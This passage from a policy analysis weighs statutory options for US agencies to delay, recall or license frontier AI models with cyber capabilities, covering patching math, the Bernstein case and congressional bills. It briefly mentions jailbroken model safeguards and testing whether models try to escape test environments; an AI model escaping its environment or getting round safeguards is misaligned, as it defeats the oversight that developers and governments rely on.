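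A statute can be unpredictable too. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later, Khan writes, companies still had no settled definition of the incidents they must report. OpenAI's blueprint has the same weakness, because several of its duties depend on an undefined phrase, "severe risk". Still, a company can read a vague law, comment on the rules that agencies write under it, and challenge a decision in court. Anthropic had almost none of these options on the afternoon when officials demanded that it fix or withdraw Fable 5. The case for a law is stronger on predictability than on the other points, because the objection is only a reason for Congress to draft carefully.

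### An illustration: how much patching a delay buys

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a head start might help defenders. Suppose a new model could find a fixed set of flaws in systems that attackers can reach, and defenders patch half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. After *t* days, the share still unpatched is 0.5 to the power *t*/30. The table also includes a slower rate, at which defenders take 90 days to patch half.

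| Length of delay | Still open if half are patched every 30 days | Still open if half are patched every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 72% | 90% |
| 30 days | 50% | 79% |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 50% |

Both columns assume that all defenders have the model or a list of the flaws. If they have neither, they cannot patch flaws that nobody has found. Nearly 100 per cent of the flaws are still open after 14, 30 or 90 days, so the delay achieves almost nothing.

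In practice, a few companies would have the model. If they maintain the software that contains 40 per cent of the flaws, and patch at the faster rate, 80 per cent of all flaws are still open after 30 days and 65 per cent after 90. Defenders would do better if everyone could take part for 30 days than if only these companies could for 90. People arguing over whether the window should last 14, 30 or 90 days can therefore overlook the more important question of who gets the model during it.

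A real delay would probably help less than the table suggests. Owners tend to patch the easy systems first, so patching would slow over time. Each new patch also gives attackers clues about the flaw it fixes, which endangers anyone slow to install it.

Open-weight models limit how long a delay can be useful. UK AISI estimates that they trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, or roughly 120 to 210 days. A 14-day delay would take up about 7 to 12 per cent of that time, a 30-day delay 14 to 25 per cent, and a 90-day delay 43 to 75 per cent. All three would end before a comparable open model normally appears. After more than four months, a government could be withholding a model with safeguards while anyone could download a comparable one without them. A longer delay could still be useful if open-weight developers catch up partly by copying closed models, because withholding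 a closed model would then slow them down too.

The months between the closed model's launch and the open one's arrival also matter, because attackers then have to get past the closed model's safeguards. If the safeguards hold, a developer could release the model to everyone at once, and defenders patching at the faster rate would have about 6 per cent of the flaws left to fix after four months. If the safeguards fail within hours, as GPT-5.6's did in UK AISI's tests, attackers may have much of the capability from the first week. A government delay is therefore most useful when the safeguards are weak, so an agency that can order a delay should test the safeguards as thoroughly as the model's hacking ability.

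### The case against

OpenAI objected to the GPT-5.6 preview because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a post for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) calls the limited time in which models can help defenders before powerful offensive capabilities become widespread the "defenders window". Delaying defenders' access to the model wastes part of that window. Early access for trusted partners partly solves this, because most hospitals install patches that software companies write and don't need the model themselves. But, as with federal agencies in the spring, early access does little for a badly configured network.

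A second objection is that no agency is ready for the work. CAISI gets about $10 million a year. By Khan's reading, a draft House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give it roughly $100 million. Khan expects paying experts who could earn more at the companies and setting up classified computing systems to be bigger obstacles than computing power. But only about five developers are at the frontier, and Khan argues that with so few, the government might do better to assess models itself than to certify a new industry of private assessors.

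An official who can delay a valuable product can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. The largest companies, in turn, can shape the rules to suit themselves. *Out of Control* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". That article and the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* both suggest that the Fable order, though it harmed Anthropic, could help the company get the regulation it wants.

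Khan describes a less dramatic form of capture. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it tests and hire people who have worked for them. The companies could then influence what counts as dangerous even if the law were neutral. Khan recommends published methods, independent validation and rules on conflicts of interest. Informal decisions can also allow favouritism, since outsiders can check little when officials choose customers or make threats by phone.

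Leaks are harder to rule out. Each extra tester with access to an unreleased model, especially a model without safeguards, is another person a spy could steal that access from. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators protect such models according to how much harm a theft could do. That would reduce the risk, but a small agency would have to match the security of companies that hostile states already target.

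Restrictions on American models could also send customers to Chinese ones, as the five senators warned. This is a stronger argument against unpredictable decisions than against a short delay known in advance. Lehane asks Congress not to let frontier safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. But in the same post he expects open models to increasingly approach today's frontier. If they do, a law can at best give defenders more time.

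### Free speech and the Bernstein case

US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something before a court has ruled it unlawful. *Out of Control* quotes critics who described the controls on Anthropic's models as "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk".

The best-known precedent for computer code is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program named Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department classed the program as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal district court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. During the case the government moved most encryption under the Commerce Department's export rules, which the department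 later used against Fable.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, so a licensing system for it needs the safeguards that the Supreme Court had required of film censors in 1965. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must go to court and prove its case. The Commerce rules fell short because they gave officials very broad grounds for refusing a licence, set no deadline once an application went to the President, and allowed no meaningful review by a court.

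The case gives critics of licensing only limited support. The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear it and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the dispute ended without a binding appellate ruling. The panel had also stressed that much software is not expressive. People don't read a model's weights to learn ideas, and running a model for customers is a commercial service. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against a website that offered a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

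However, people do read a model's answers, and a recall stops all of them, including those that have nothing to do with hacking. A court could well accept a narrow law on cyber-capable models, but this will be uncertain until a case tests it. Until then, *Bernstein* is most useful as a guide to drafting. A law with short deadlines, definite criteria and quick access to a judge would have a much better chance of surviving a legal challenge than one that lets officials delay indefinitely.

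### Four designs

Congress could give an agency a right to be notified, a fixed period for testing, a power to recall released models, or a power to license every release. Each option addresses some objections better than others.

| Design | Delay for defenders | Capacity needed | Room for favouritism | Time lost to rivals | Risk under speech law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | None | Small | Small | None | Low |
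| Fixed testing window, then automatic release | Limited | Large, in short bursts | Small if results cannot block release | Limited | Moderate |
| Power to recall, with reasons and appeal | None before release | Moderate | Limited by courts | Small unless used | Moderate |
| Full licensing | Open-ended | Very large | Large | Open-ended | High |

A duty to notify would make a briefing like CISA's in April compulsory. It avoids most of the objections because it takes no decision away from the developer. But as the illustration shows, it does little for defenders if the notice contains only a date and a general warning. The law would need to require information they can use, such as the names of products with serious unpatched flaws, which would bring back some of the risk of leaks. Congress could pass disclosure rules fairly quickly. Khan considers transparency the easiest part of OpenAI's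 blueprint to put into practice, and developers already publish safety frameworks and reports that a law could build on.

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models within a fixed window before public release, once the agency has the expertise and resources. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but Khan points out that the testing requirement is then weakest when the agency is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

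A House bill, the American AI Security Act, would give NSA a review period before release and more power over it. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give NSA covered models and details of their training, tests and release plans. NSA would have 30 days to evaluate each model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. At the faster patching rate in the illustration, 60 days would leave a quarter of the flaws open. But if only NSA has the model during those days and its conflict of interest keeps it from passing on what it finds, nearly all would stay open.

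Anthropic's framework sets out options for an agency that could ban further releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already on the market. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. The agency could act only if a developer had not completed the required reports, its evaluator was biased or unqualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

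Under one option, the agency would have to sue to obtain a remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set time unless a court upheld it. Developers could get a fast appeal, and the agency would have to treat models of equal capability alike. These terms come close to what the *Bernstein* panel wanted. They would probably have prevented the Fable order, because a rival company's report of a narrow jailbreak is not one of the listed violations. Anthropic published the framework two days before that order, so it did not write the list in response, but the company clearly benefits from such limits.

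If the limits bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, it cannot recall a model because of secret intelligence that the evaluator has never seen. That gives up much of the advantage governments are supposed to have. Anthropic allows for a government body to serve as an evaluator eventually, which would help if that body had access to the intelligence. Congress would then have to make sure that the evaluator and the agency bringing the lawsuit did not simply repeat each other's views.

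Full licensing would forbid release until an agency approved the model. It deals most directly with the gap between what developers gain and what others lose, and a dangerous model could not be released just because an overloaded agency had failed to review it. Every objection also applies most strongly to this design. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, called for an "FDA for AI", after the American drug regulator, but the administration later walked his comments back, according to Out of Control. A reader of that article replied that a real drug regulator at least has a slow but clear path to approval that companies can plan around. The reader thought the Fable order had the recall power without that path.

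Regulators of drugs and aircraft also learned much of what they know from past accidents. A Semafor columnist compares today's models with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to make safe. An agency that licensed models now would often have to guess, though this doesn't rule out regulation.

Congress could also combine the designs. A law might require notice and a 30-day test, give software makers the model at the start of that period, and let the agency ask a court for a recall later. The early access would help defenders most, and requiring a court's approval for recalls would make it harder for officials to favour one company. Such a law would still need more testers than CAISI has and would not cover open models from abroad.

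### Positions on a statutory power

Anthropic wants government to be able to block the release of AI models. On 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models should go through rigorous testing, like cars, aircraft or drugs, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for legal authority beyond current law and the proposals in Congress. The company maintained this position after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, saying in a 12 June statement that the power should be part of a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, Anthropic added that the same rules should apply to all frontier developers.

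OpenAI's position changed during the year, though perhaps less than its tone. Its June blueprint already proposed mandatory tests. On 9 September Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" for the few laboratories at the frontier and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The post also proposes that governments set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. It does not propose letting an agency enforce those standards by blocking a release, and it still refers readers to the blueprint, which rules that out.

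The administration has refused to create a licensing system. The White House wrote in the June order that it would not "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the order accordingly bars licensing. The administration does want a federal AI law, but its March 2026 proposals sought largely light-touch rules that would override state AI laws, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*. Those proposals came before Claude Mythos Preview, and the administration's later use of export controls shows that it is willing to block a model even though it rejects a standing power to do so.

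Some members of Congress want more testing without saying who should make the final decision. In October, Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Rounds, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the head of the White House AI task force and the White House science office. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* describes the letter as a call for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that they wanted federal safety standards and more rigorous testing, including tests of whether models try to escape their test environments. Their November letter asked for CISA to help spread defensive AI tools to critical infrastructure.

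Cantwell's own framework, published on 7 October, comes closer to controlling releases. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that NIST would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing a covered model. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, welcomes the role for NIST because its standards are usually voluntary and easy to revise. But if developers had to pass the audits before release, they would in practice have to meet the standards.

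The pending bills differ just as widely. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so the bill stops short of full licensing. By contrast, the bipartisan AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST develop voluntary standards for protecting models and using AI in defence, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

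Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was reworking her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. They also note that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

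Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A law that let an agency block a release would therefore need some Republican votes in the Senate, and many more if the president vetoed it.
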